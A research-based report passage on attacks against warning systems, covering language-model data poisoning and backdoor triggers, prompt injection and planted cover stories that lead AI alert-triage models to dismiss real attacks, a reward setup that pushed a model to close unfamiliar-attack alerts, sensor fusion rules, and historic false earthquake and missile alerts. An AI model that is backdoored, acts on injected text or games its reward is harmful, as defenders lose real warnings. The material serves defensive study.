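Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker plants documents in the training data to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the model's size. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the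 numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. In the largest models' training data, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion word fragments, or 0.00016%.

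The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a particular job. Even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. This may matter more to a warning centre than the first result, because a centre is more likely to adapt an existing model using its own records of past alarms than to train one from scratch. Anyone who can write to those records could train the model to dismiss a particular kind of alarm.

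The researchers did not demonstrate an attack like that, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more documents. A backdoor that makes a model misidentify the cargo of one chosen ship would be much more complex. The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that companies apply before release, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The study shows that a huge training set is no protection by itself, but not how many documents it would take to plant a convincing false warning.

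### Hidden instructions in security alerts

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Computer security is especially exposed to it because intruders write part of the evidence. A server log records the username that someone typed and the web address they requested, so an attacker can use either to insert instructions for the model that later checks the log for attacks.

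Pandey and Bhujang also measured this, using GPT-4o-mini to sort logs into harmless and malicious. Direct commands to ignore previous instructions never worked, but false claims to speak for a security administrator led the model to label 68% of the malicious logs harmless. Marking the log contents as untrusted data, and telling the model so, cut this to 15%. A stricter defence that also limited the model to fixed labels did worse, at 33%, because the false claim had already influenced the model's choice of label.

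Newer models resist plain commands better, but a false explanation can still mislead them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company network based on Google's published descriptions of its own network. Two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, decided which alerts human analysts would see. Fixed commands inserted into the logs hid one attack from the analysts when flash-lite made the decisions, and none when Gemini 4 did.

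Canale then tried an adaptive attacker, a program that wrote a cover story for each attack, using ordinary-looking excuses such as authorised maintenance. It received only the verdict and tried again. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% of the attacks that it would otherwise have passed on, all at the first attempt, although the attacker was allowed four. Flash-lite dismissed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Telling a model to treat everything it reads as data does not help here, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction.

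Results on how well models resist injected commands in general are mixed. According to Huxiu, Google says that the success rate of indirect prompt injection against Gemini 4 Carbon has fallen to 0%. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs on long tasks and found that a substantial share of attacks still worked, and that greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. The two findings are compatible because Google's figure is for one model. A model that never follows injected commands could still rely on false information planted in the text it reads.

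A separate detector can also screen text for injected commands before the model reads it, but like any detector, it must trade missed attacks against false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that several released detectors, at their default thresholds, flagged a fifth of harmless outputs from the tools that AI agents use. When the threshold was set to keep false alarms rare, they missed almost every attack. At the same false-alarm rate, one of these detectors had caught nearly every injection in an older test built from emails and tables, so a good published score may be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a particular warning centre's text.

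If the model is allowed to act, the damage can also go beyond a wrong label. *NetInjectBench* (2026) used 130 scenarios to test models that operate communication networks. Defences that relied on instructions to the model or on a second model as judge reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them.

### What the tools save

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that people working without them also make mistakes, and that no team could read everything by hand. In Canale's simulation, the network recorded over 420,000 events a day, which ordinary software reduced to 85 alerts. Adding Gemini 4 cut the false alerts among them from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, for less than a cent per alert. That would leave analysts more time for the real ones.

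Language models can also be accurate at the task when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts from two existing datasets. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, identified every real attack in one dataset and correctly dismissed 46 of 50 false alerts. GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate on the other, which contained 35 alerts, but only five were real attacks and GPT-5 missed one. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86%, so accuracy is a poor measure when most alerts are false. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.4% on the same alerts, which suggests that Pandey and Bhujang's results may overstate the weakness of better models.

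Sorting alerts with a language model saves time, but the model can miss real attacks even when nobody tries to deceive it. In runs of Canale's simulation with no planted cover story, Gemini 4 judged every alert and removed from the analysts' queue 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected. Flash-lite removed 17.

Training a model to save more time can make it dismiss more alerts about unfamiliar attacks. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alert and 0 for passing it on, and −1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for passing it on. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and passing it on scores 0.5p. Closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so the model does best by closing even an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar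 types of attack across six runs, up from 36% before. Canale suggests that the reward explains the increase but could not test this directly.

A better design limits what the model can decide. In Canale's final design, a fixed rule sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only when it reports high confidence. Over three simulated periods, the earlier software detected 127 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of them regardless of the model's decisions, and Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25 while removing two thirds of the false alerts. An adaptive attacker with four rounds of feedback tried to suppress alerts for seven attacks and failed each time.

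Gemini 4's judgement was still unreliable. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. Having several alerts per attack and a rule that the model could not override protected against its mistakes. In three further simulated periods, the model missed four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it.

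The simulation also gave the software complete logs of every system, which real networks rarely have. On types of attack that Canale had kept out of the tuning, the whole system detected only 17%, and a language model that sorts alerts cannot catch an attack that never triggered an alert.

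## Combining sources, and what an attacker gains from each rule

In Canale's simulated network, most attacks stayed visible because each one set off several alerts and the language model rarely closed them all. Many warning systems rely on the same redundancy, combining several sources before they raise an alarm. A fusion rule turns those sources into one decision, and the choice of rule determines whether an attacker will find it easier to fake an alarm or to block one.

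### The arithmetic of three rules

Suppose each source has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

If two sources must both report the event, the hit rate is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If either source suffices, the system misses an event only when both sources miss it. The hit rate is then 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If at least two of three sources must report the event, the hit rate is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 0.993, and the false-alarm rate is 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.0003.

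If the system makes one decision a day, it gives a false alarm about every 50 days when either of two sources can trigger an alert, every nine years when two of three must agree, and every 27 years when both of two must agree. Requiring two of three sources to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than relying on a single source, because a third independent source adds information. Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

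An attacker who completely controls one source can try to suppress an alarm by keeping that source from reporting an event, or try to trigger a false alarm by making it report one.

| Rule | Normal hit rate | Normal false-alarm rate | Hit rate if the attacker silences one source | False-alarm rate if the attacker triggers one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
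| Both of two must agree | 0.9025 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Either of two suffices | 0.9975 | 0.0199 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.993 | 0.0003 | 0.9025 | 0.0199 |

When both sources must agree, the attacker can block every alarm but can't raise one without a chance error from the other source. When either source is enough, the attacker can raise an alarm at will but can barely affect the hit rate. When two of three sources must agree and the attacker controls one, silencing it means the other two must agree, and triggering it means either of the others is enough. Whatever the attacker does with that source, the hit rate therefore stays at 0.9025 or above and the false-alarm rate at 0.0199 or below.

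If an alarm requires k of n sources, an attacker must control k of them to fake an alarm at will and n − k + 1 to block every alarm. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising k makes faking harder and blocking easier by the same amount. A majority rule makes the two numbers roughly equal, which is sensible only if false alarms and missed alarms are about equally harmful.

The rules also differ in how strongly an alarm indicates a real event. An alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That factor is 95 for a single source, about 50 when either of two suffices, about 3,300 for two of three, and 9,025 when both of two must agree. Even with a factor of 9,025, most alarms are false when the event is as rare as a missile attack. If an attacker has permanently triggered one of the two sources that must agree, the factor falls to 95 because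 the compromised source no longer adds information.

### Larger networks

Research on "Byzantine" sensors, which are compromised and send false reports, covers systems with hundreds of sensors. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a simple majority vote is the best rule when all sensors are equally accurate and each is as likely to raise a false alarm as to miss an event. The paper also describes the point at which an attacker controls enough sensors to make the combined decision no better than a coin toss. In a very large network, the attacker needs more than half of the sensors to do this.

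That result is less reassuring for a system with few sources. In the three-source example, an attacker who controls only a third of the sources can still raise the false-alarm rate about 67-fold. An attacker who controls one source can do much less with five sources and a majority of three, lowering the hit rate only to 0.986 and raising the false-alarm rate only to 0.0006. An attacker who controls two of the five can lower the hit rate to 0.857 and raise the false-alarm rate to 0.03.

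*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) works out an attacker's best strategy against a system that uses a majority vote and does not adapt. The chance of a wrong decision is a quasi-convex function of how often a compromised sensor flips its report, so it is highest at one end of the range, and the attacker does best by flipping always or never. This result holds while the share of compromised sensors is below a limit, which is about 47% for a large network of sensors as accurate as those above.

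A sensor that always sends false reports will constantly disagree with its neighbours, and a defender can look for that pattern. The 2025 work describes one defence that excludes any sensor whose reports deviate from the statistics of uncompromised ones. This requires enough uncompromised sensors for comparison, because a disagreement between two sources shows only that one is wrong, while a third source usually shows which one. An attacker who falsifies reports only once, on the day that matters, leaves no history of disagreement to detect.

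### Two signals at a hospital bedside

Hospitals have a strong reason to require agreement, because bedside monitors give nurses so many false alarms. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) measured what an attacker gains from that requirement, in an experiment on archived recordings rather than a working monitor.

The recordings come from a public collection of 750 intensive-care alarms that experts had labelled true or false. The recordings for 627 of them (231 true and 396 false) include both an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a pulse signal from a light sensor. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second stretches, tampered with copies of some, and ran the same alarm program on the original and the copy to see whether an attack had created or removed an alarm. They could not have done this with a recording of a real attack,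 because nobody would know what the sensor would otherwise have shown.

The study compared two simple monitors, one that used the ECG alone and one that raised an alarm only if the ECG and the pulse signal showed the same problem. The alarms covered hearts that had stopped or were beating dangerously slowly or dangerously fast.

Without any attack, requiring both signals to agree removed most false alarms. On recordings that experts had labelled as false alarms, the ECG monitor alone raised the false alarm again in 52% of cases for a stopped heart, 42% for a slow one and 40% for a fast one. With the agreement rule, the rates fell to 4.5%, zero and 20%, though the last figure is one case out of five. On normal stretches before the alarm, the share with a false alarm fell from 15% to 3.7%.

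The hit rate also fell, by far more than in the worked example. It went from 88% to 65% for a stopped heart, from 85% to 56% for a slow one, and from 82% to 20% for a fast one. The pulse signal is least reliable when the heart races, and a system that requires agreement can't have a better hit rate than its weaker source.

Some of the attacks that followed replayed an earlier piece of recording, some changed the signal but kept it within a plausible range, and some pushed it outside that range. The ranges reported below cover all three types, while each coordinated row covers one.

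| Signal the attacker alters | Alarms created, ECG alone | Alarms created, both must agree | Alarms suppressed, ECG alone | Alarms suppressed, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse only | 0% | 0.6–5.5% | 0% | 23–45% |
| ECG only | 6–41% | 0.2–2.2% | 10–36% | 16–40% |
| Both, coordinated replay | 6% | 0.7% | 32% | 48% |
| Both, coordinated values outside the plausible range | 40% | 37% | 23% | 28% |

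The top row shows the drawback of the agreement rule most clearly. An attacker who controls only the pulse sensor has no influence over a monitor that ignores it. If the monitor requires the pulse signal to agree, the same attacker can suppress between 23% and 45% of the alarms the monitor would otherwise have raised. Under the same rule, however, an attacker who controls only one channel can create almost no false alarms. Both effects are in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

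In the arithmetic, the attacker blocks every alarm, but here fewer than half disappeared, most likely because the attacks were not aimed at the alarm. The researchers set them in advance, many lasted only a second or two, and none adapted to the monitor. An attacker trying to hide a stopped heart would probably block more than 45% of the alarms.

The suppression figures for the agreement rule also come from only 47 stretches of recording. With so few, chance could move the 48% for coordinated replay by about 14 percentage points either way, so the study can't show that coordinated replay suppresses more alarms than replaying the pulse signal alone, which suppressed 38%. The whole benchmark has other limits. Its two monitors are simple programs written for the study, and commercial ones may behave differently. It leaves out alarms that depend on the shape of each heartbeat, every recording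 is about five minutes long, and some patients may appear more than once.

Coordinated replay was also very hard to detect. The researchers tried six general anomaly detectors and a seventh program that checked whether a pulse followed each heartbeat after a normal delay. The detectors rated the tampered stretch as more suspicious than the clean original only 50% to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Altering both signals without coordinating them was easier to catch than altering just one, because the two signals then contradicted each other more.

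A program trained on labelled examples of attacks recognised them, but it was useless for deciding which alarms to trust. Of 92 stretches of signal showing a real emergency, it identified two and labelled 71 as attacks. A hospital that discarded every signal the program labelled as an attack would suppress most of its true alarms, even when there was no attack. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins conclude that detecting coordinated attacks probably requires evidence from outside the signals, such as device provenance or cryptographic proof that the data came from the sensor unaltered.

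### When sources fail together

All the figures in the worked example depend on independence. Suppose that on 1 day in 1,000 a shared fault makes both sources report an event that is not happening. When both must agree, the false-alarm rate is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times the original 0.0001. A false alarm every 27 years has become one every two and a half years. The same fault raises the rate about fourfold for two of three, if it affects all three sources, and by only 5% when either source suffices. The rule that looked safest against false alarms therefore loses most of its advantage.

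Better detectors would hardly help. If each source became ten times less prone to false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate would fall only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because the shared fault accounts for nearly all of it. Adding more sources would hardly help either if the same fault affected them. By contrast, a shared fault that silences the sources does the most harm, proportionally, when either source alone is enough to trigger an alert. In that case, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the fault raises the share of missed events from 0.25% to 0.35%.

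The false ShakeAlert message of 4 December 2025 was an accident. Five members of Congress later wrote to the head of USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking when none occurred (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). Much of the reason was a communications fault that three of the five stations shared.

The fault may have started at a single station. Graff reports a preliminary finding by the Nevada Seismological Laboratory that a faulty power system at one station played a role. A project scientist at Berkeley said that the station had created the data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data but did not. USGS also says its software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case".

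ShakeAlert also requires distance between sensors. Its chief scientist told FOX 5 DC (*USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025) that an alert needs at least four sensors, placed about 20 km apart. The spacing protects against false alerts from a passing truck or a building site, which can shake only nearby sensors. It doesn't help when distant stations send their data over the same faulty link. If the software had counted stations on one link as a single source, it would have counted three sources instead of five and sent no alert. However, that rule would delay or prevent alerts for real earthquakes in areas where most stations share a link.

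Staff monitor the system around the clock, but that morning they checked the data only after the alert had gone out. The operators then temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. The alert was the first false one since the system began sending public alerts in October 2019, so the combination of rules had worked well in ordinary use.

Older figures suggest that independent errors were never the main danger. Meier and colleagues found that, in Southern California data from before public alerts began, one of ShakeAlert's algorithms treated an average of 184 noise signals a day as possible earthquakes. If those errors came at random moments, four of them would fall within the same ten seconds about once in nine years, and the stations would rarely be neighbours. Yet ShakeAlert declared false events several times a year. Other algorithms and regions must account for part of that gap, but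 shared causes probably account for much of it. One such cause is a strong distant earthquake, whose waves reach many stations at nearly the same time.

An attacker can exploit a fault that several sensors share. Nearly 1,700 stations feed ShakeAlert, but an attacker needs only four to fake an event, and might gain control of three at once through a single communications link. To block a real alert, the attacker would have to silence nearly every station close enough to record the earthquake. The useful measure of such a system's security is therefore the number of separate things an attacker has to compromise, which may be much smaller than the number of sensors.

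### A fault in the combining step

The sources all share the software that combines them. On 16 October 2026, Japan's earthquake warning system told people from Hokkaido to central Japan to expect strong shaking. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026) explains that the agency's processing had placed an earthquake in the Kuril Islands and estimated its magnitude at 9.9, which would be larger than any earthquake on record.

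The real earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 near Kamchatka, much farther away and about 160 km deep. 李 and 陈 (2026) report in *日本气象厅就错发紧急地震预警致歉* that people in Hakodate felt slight shaking and that the agency cancelled the warning after about eight minutes. An increase of three units of magnitude corresponds to roughly 30,000 times as much energy.

This too was an accident, caused by faults in the central processing rather than at the stations. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* describes two faults that the agency's investigation found. A programming defect let the software use one location to calculate the magnitude and another to calculate the expected shaking. Separately, a human error during a system update had disabled a distance filter, so the calculation included stations far from the earthquake. The agency had added that filter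 in 2020 to prevent a repeat of an earlier overestimate, according to 春夏冬's *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (2026). The agency finished correcting both faults by 17 November.

No rule about how many stations must agree could have prevented this, since accurate readings from every station would have passed through the same faulty calculation. Adding sensors likewise gives little protection if an attacker can alter the AI model that combines sources, or feed it data that exploit its weaknesses. A check outside the calculation could help. For example, a program that held back any magnitude above the historical record would have stopped this alert, but not one with a false magnitude of 8.

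### Two kinds of physics for missile warning

Missile warning uses a fusion rule called dual phenomenology, which is designed to guard against common-cause failure. It is a version of "both must agree" that requires the two sensor types confirming an attack to use different physical principles. The United States relies mainly on infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and on radar, which detects echoes from the missile itself.

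The condition matters because many natural causes of error affect only one kind of sensor. The US instruction that Hayes analyses lists the aurora and solar glare among the background noise that operators must distinguish from a launch. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. The instruction relies on stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites watch the same launch from different angles. This would not satisfy the rule, because both satellites rely on the same physical principle.

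Using two sensors that rely on different physics does not protect the parts of the chain they share. Under the 2011 instruction, each report travels over a fast communications path and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, so the same message can arrive twice. The correlation centre has to delete the second copy, or one sensor's detection might look like two. Officers can guard against such errors by checking with the sensor sites directly, as they did during the false US alerts of 1979 and 1980.

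The requirement delays the warning, because a satellite can detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Even a missile 1,000 km up is visible only to radars within about 3,400 km of the point beneath it. Forward sites shorten the delay, and the US has early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain as well as at home.

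According to War on the Rocks, a military-affairs publication, US planners worked with about 30 minutes and reserved at least five for launching their own missiles. The remaining 25 had to cover detection by satellite and radar, assessment by operators, communication with the president and the decision itself. Waiting for radar uses up part of those 25 minutes.

Requiring agreement also lets an attacker veto a warning, as in the hospital experiment. A country planning a first strike could prevent confirmation by deceiving or disabling only one of the two sensor types. A disabled sensor is conspicuous, and the US instruction requires units to report outages, but falsified "all clear" data would be harder to notice. This risk is accepted for warnings that may lead to a nuclear launch because a false alarm could be catastrophic, while retaliation may still be possible after a missed attack.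 The US system for detecting nuclear explosions provides a third kind of evidence, but only after a weapon has gone off.

### AI fusion in place of two confirmations

China now has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require dual phenomenology. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a Jamestown Foundation analysis, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that it probably does not. They argue that the Chinese military wants to be able to retaliate before incoming warheads explode and prefers technical remedies for false alarms to procedures that would slow its response. One such remedy is a machine-learning model that combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment.

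A model that combines sources can average out noise, keep working when one sensor fails and reach a conclusion sooner. It can also use the strength of each detection, which a yes-or-no vote ignores. If noise were the only problem, a well-trained combined model would probably make fewer errors than a rule requiring two separate confirmations.

If a model weights detections by their strength, an attacker who manipulates one source can outweigh the lack of an alarm from the other. In the worked example, an alarm from one source multiplies the odds of a real event by 95, two alarms multiply them by 9,025, and the lack of an alarm from one source divides them by about 20. Suppose a model instead scores each detection by how convincing it looks, and an attacker manipulates the infrared data so well that the model multiplies the odds by a million. The lack of a radar alarm reduces this only to about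 50,000, so the model is more confident than it would be after two ordinary detections. Dual phenomenology would not have confirmed the event, because the radar detected nothing.

A designer could limit the damage by capping how far any one sensor type can move the result. If the cap is below the alarm threshold, a second type has to contribute, and the system again requires something like dual phenomenology.

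Richter and Tom are more concerned that officers who receive a single high-confidence result may be unable to tell which sensors support it, much as readers of the report on the Chinese ship could not tell that a chatbot had identified the cargo. With minutes left, officers may accept that result instead of waiting for two separate assessments. The concern applies to the US as well as China, since Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect the US to use AI to merge satellite and radar data too.

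The evidence about China is indirect, largely technical papers and military textbooks, because the warning system and the conditions for nuclear use are secret. Research papers show what engineers find interesting, which may differ from what commanders have adopted. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the main concern was missed detections, an emphasis US military analysts did not share. Some Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. One, writing in the military's official newspaper in 2021, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has automated it.

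Dual phenomenology works less well for cruise missiles and bombers. They give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so an infrared satellite may be unable to confirm what a radar detects. Richter and Tom suggest that China wants warning of these weapons mainly for air defence, where a false alarm matters less.

They also say their assessment would change if they saw evidence that Chinese commanders treat the combined verdict as advice and still check individual sensors, that each sensor type has a separate algorithm that reaches its own conclusion, or that Chinese leaders are discussing the risk of false alarms more openly. Few of these signs appear in the Chinese writings they examined, but a country could keep such safeguards secret along with the rest of its warning system.

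## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

China keeps its warning system secret, but the United States has declassified many records of its false missile warnings from 1979 and 1980. In eight months, four accidental alerts each led US commanders to hold an emergency conference about an attack that was not happening. In two cases, computer equipment reported missiles that no sensor had detected. In the other two, sensors had detected real objects, and officers had to work out whether they were a threat.

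### The ladder of conferences

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, analysed warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of these conferences. US Senators Hart and Goldwater had investigated the alerts at the request of the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

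| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | To judge whether a detection was a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To assess the threat and order first steps to help US forces survive | 4 |
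| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | To bring in the people who could order retaliation | 0, and none at any earlier date |

Officers held about four routine missile display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Some followed changes to the sensors, and others followed natural events that satellites had detected. Conferences about possible threats to North America took place every three or four days, with one threat assessment conference for every 37 of them.

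NORAD's commander ended a display conference by judging whether a threat existed. The next level was a threat assessment conference. Under White House procedures from 1977, a NORAD assessment of medium or high confidence would have immediately turned that conference into a missile attack conference.

Officials disagreed about how common false alarms were. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Jimmy Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven since 1960 and that NORAD's assessed confidence had been "no" each time. NORAD spokesmen later told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults alone might produce false information two or three times a year. Nobody could check that estimate, because NORAD kept no record of such faults before June 1980.

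### 9 November 1979

Staff at Cheyenne Mountain had scheduled a test of new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to simulate a third world war on an offline backup system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the simulated attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Maryland centre shortly before 9 a.m. SAC's screens showed it too. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

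Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a top-secret report to Carter. Odom (1979), Brzezinski's military assistant, sent him the report in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. They began the procedures for a mass missile raid, and a senior officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

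Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies, because some sensors sent data directly to their posts as well as through NORAD. After about a minute, NORAD's officers also began to see inconsistencies. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

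The alert still caused posture changes, meaning that forces moved to higher readiness. NORAD launched ten fighters. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a plane from which the president could direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the defense secretary aboard.

Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered higher alert for any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019) says that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's version is favoured by his access to the military's records and by the fact that he was writing in secret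 less than two weeks after the incident. But he was also defending the system, and the same report suggested reassuring points to make to Congress and the press.

Sources also disagree about NORAD's first judgement. In a headline, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that test data reached the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to state its confidence that no attack was under way. The second account fits the other evidence better. According to Brown's report, the warning was dismissed within six minutes, and NORAD officers told Hart in December that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. The 1977 procedures would also have required a missile attack conference if NORAD had confirmed an attack, and none was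 held.

### The "training tape"

According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Archive calls that story a distortion, but PBS still uses "The training tape incident" as a heading.

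A tape may still have been involved, but the story that a person picked up the wrong tape lacks support. In a message to NATO allies that month, the State Department blamed the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape and said that no operator had made an error.

NORAD never established the exact cause. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD officers told Hart that they had recognised the danger of testing on the live computers and had asked for a separate system, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

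### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about the November alert may describe a different alert. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account therefore places the call on 9 November 1979. UPI (2019) wrote that NORAD's analysts saw the missiles at 3 a.m. that day.

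Kimball places the call on 3 June 1980, and the timing supports that date. The November alert began shortly before 9 a.m., while the June alert began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The numbers also fit June better, since SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 that night. Odom later wrote that he had monitored the June conference call and found it "eerie". Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story many years later and may have combined the two alerts.

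### 3 and 6 June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen falsely showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The display vanished too quickly for anyone to respond, but NORAD began to investigate. Six days later, the false display lasted much longer. The times below come from Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and from Hart and Goldwater.

| Time since the first false display | What happened on 3 June |
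|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, and soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by long-range warning radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
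| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The Pentagon ends a threat assessment conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's officers telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that it had no sign of a launch. The missiles then disappeared from SAC's screen, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their planes. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown, the president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off, and the senior watch officer at the Pentagon told its crew to hold there.

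The duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts already thought the data were false. But calling the conference automatically started other preparations. The airborne command post of the US Pacific Command got ready to leave and took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours.

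The false numbers came from a communications device at NORAD that put warning data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly, even when it had nothing to report, so that the other posts could check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200", and the numbers differed between posts.

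NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. This helped its officers reject the warning, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Engineers added a program to catch the error if it happened again. On 6 June they ran the computers in the same configuration as on the night of the alert, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m., and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Maryland centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent crews to their planes to start the engines.

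This time the Pentagon called a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, notes that the president's airborne command post did not move and that the incident did not escalate to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, nevertheless lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference. The memo and Brown's account are probably right, since both date from within days of the event and agree with the Senate's count of four.

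Even the chip is only a likely cause. Hart and Goldwater list it as the established cause, after tests had ruled out tarnish on its pins. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### Alerts that began with real objects

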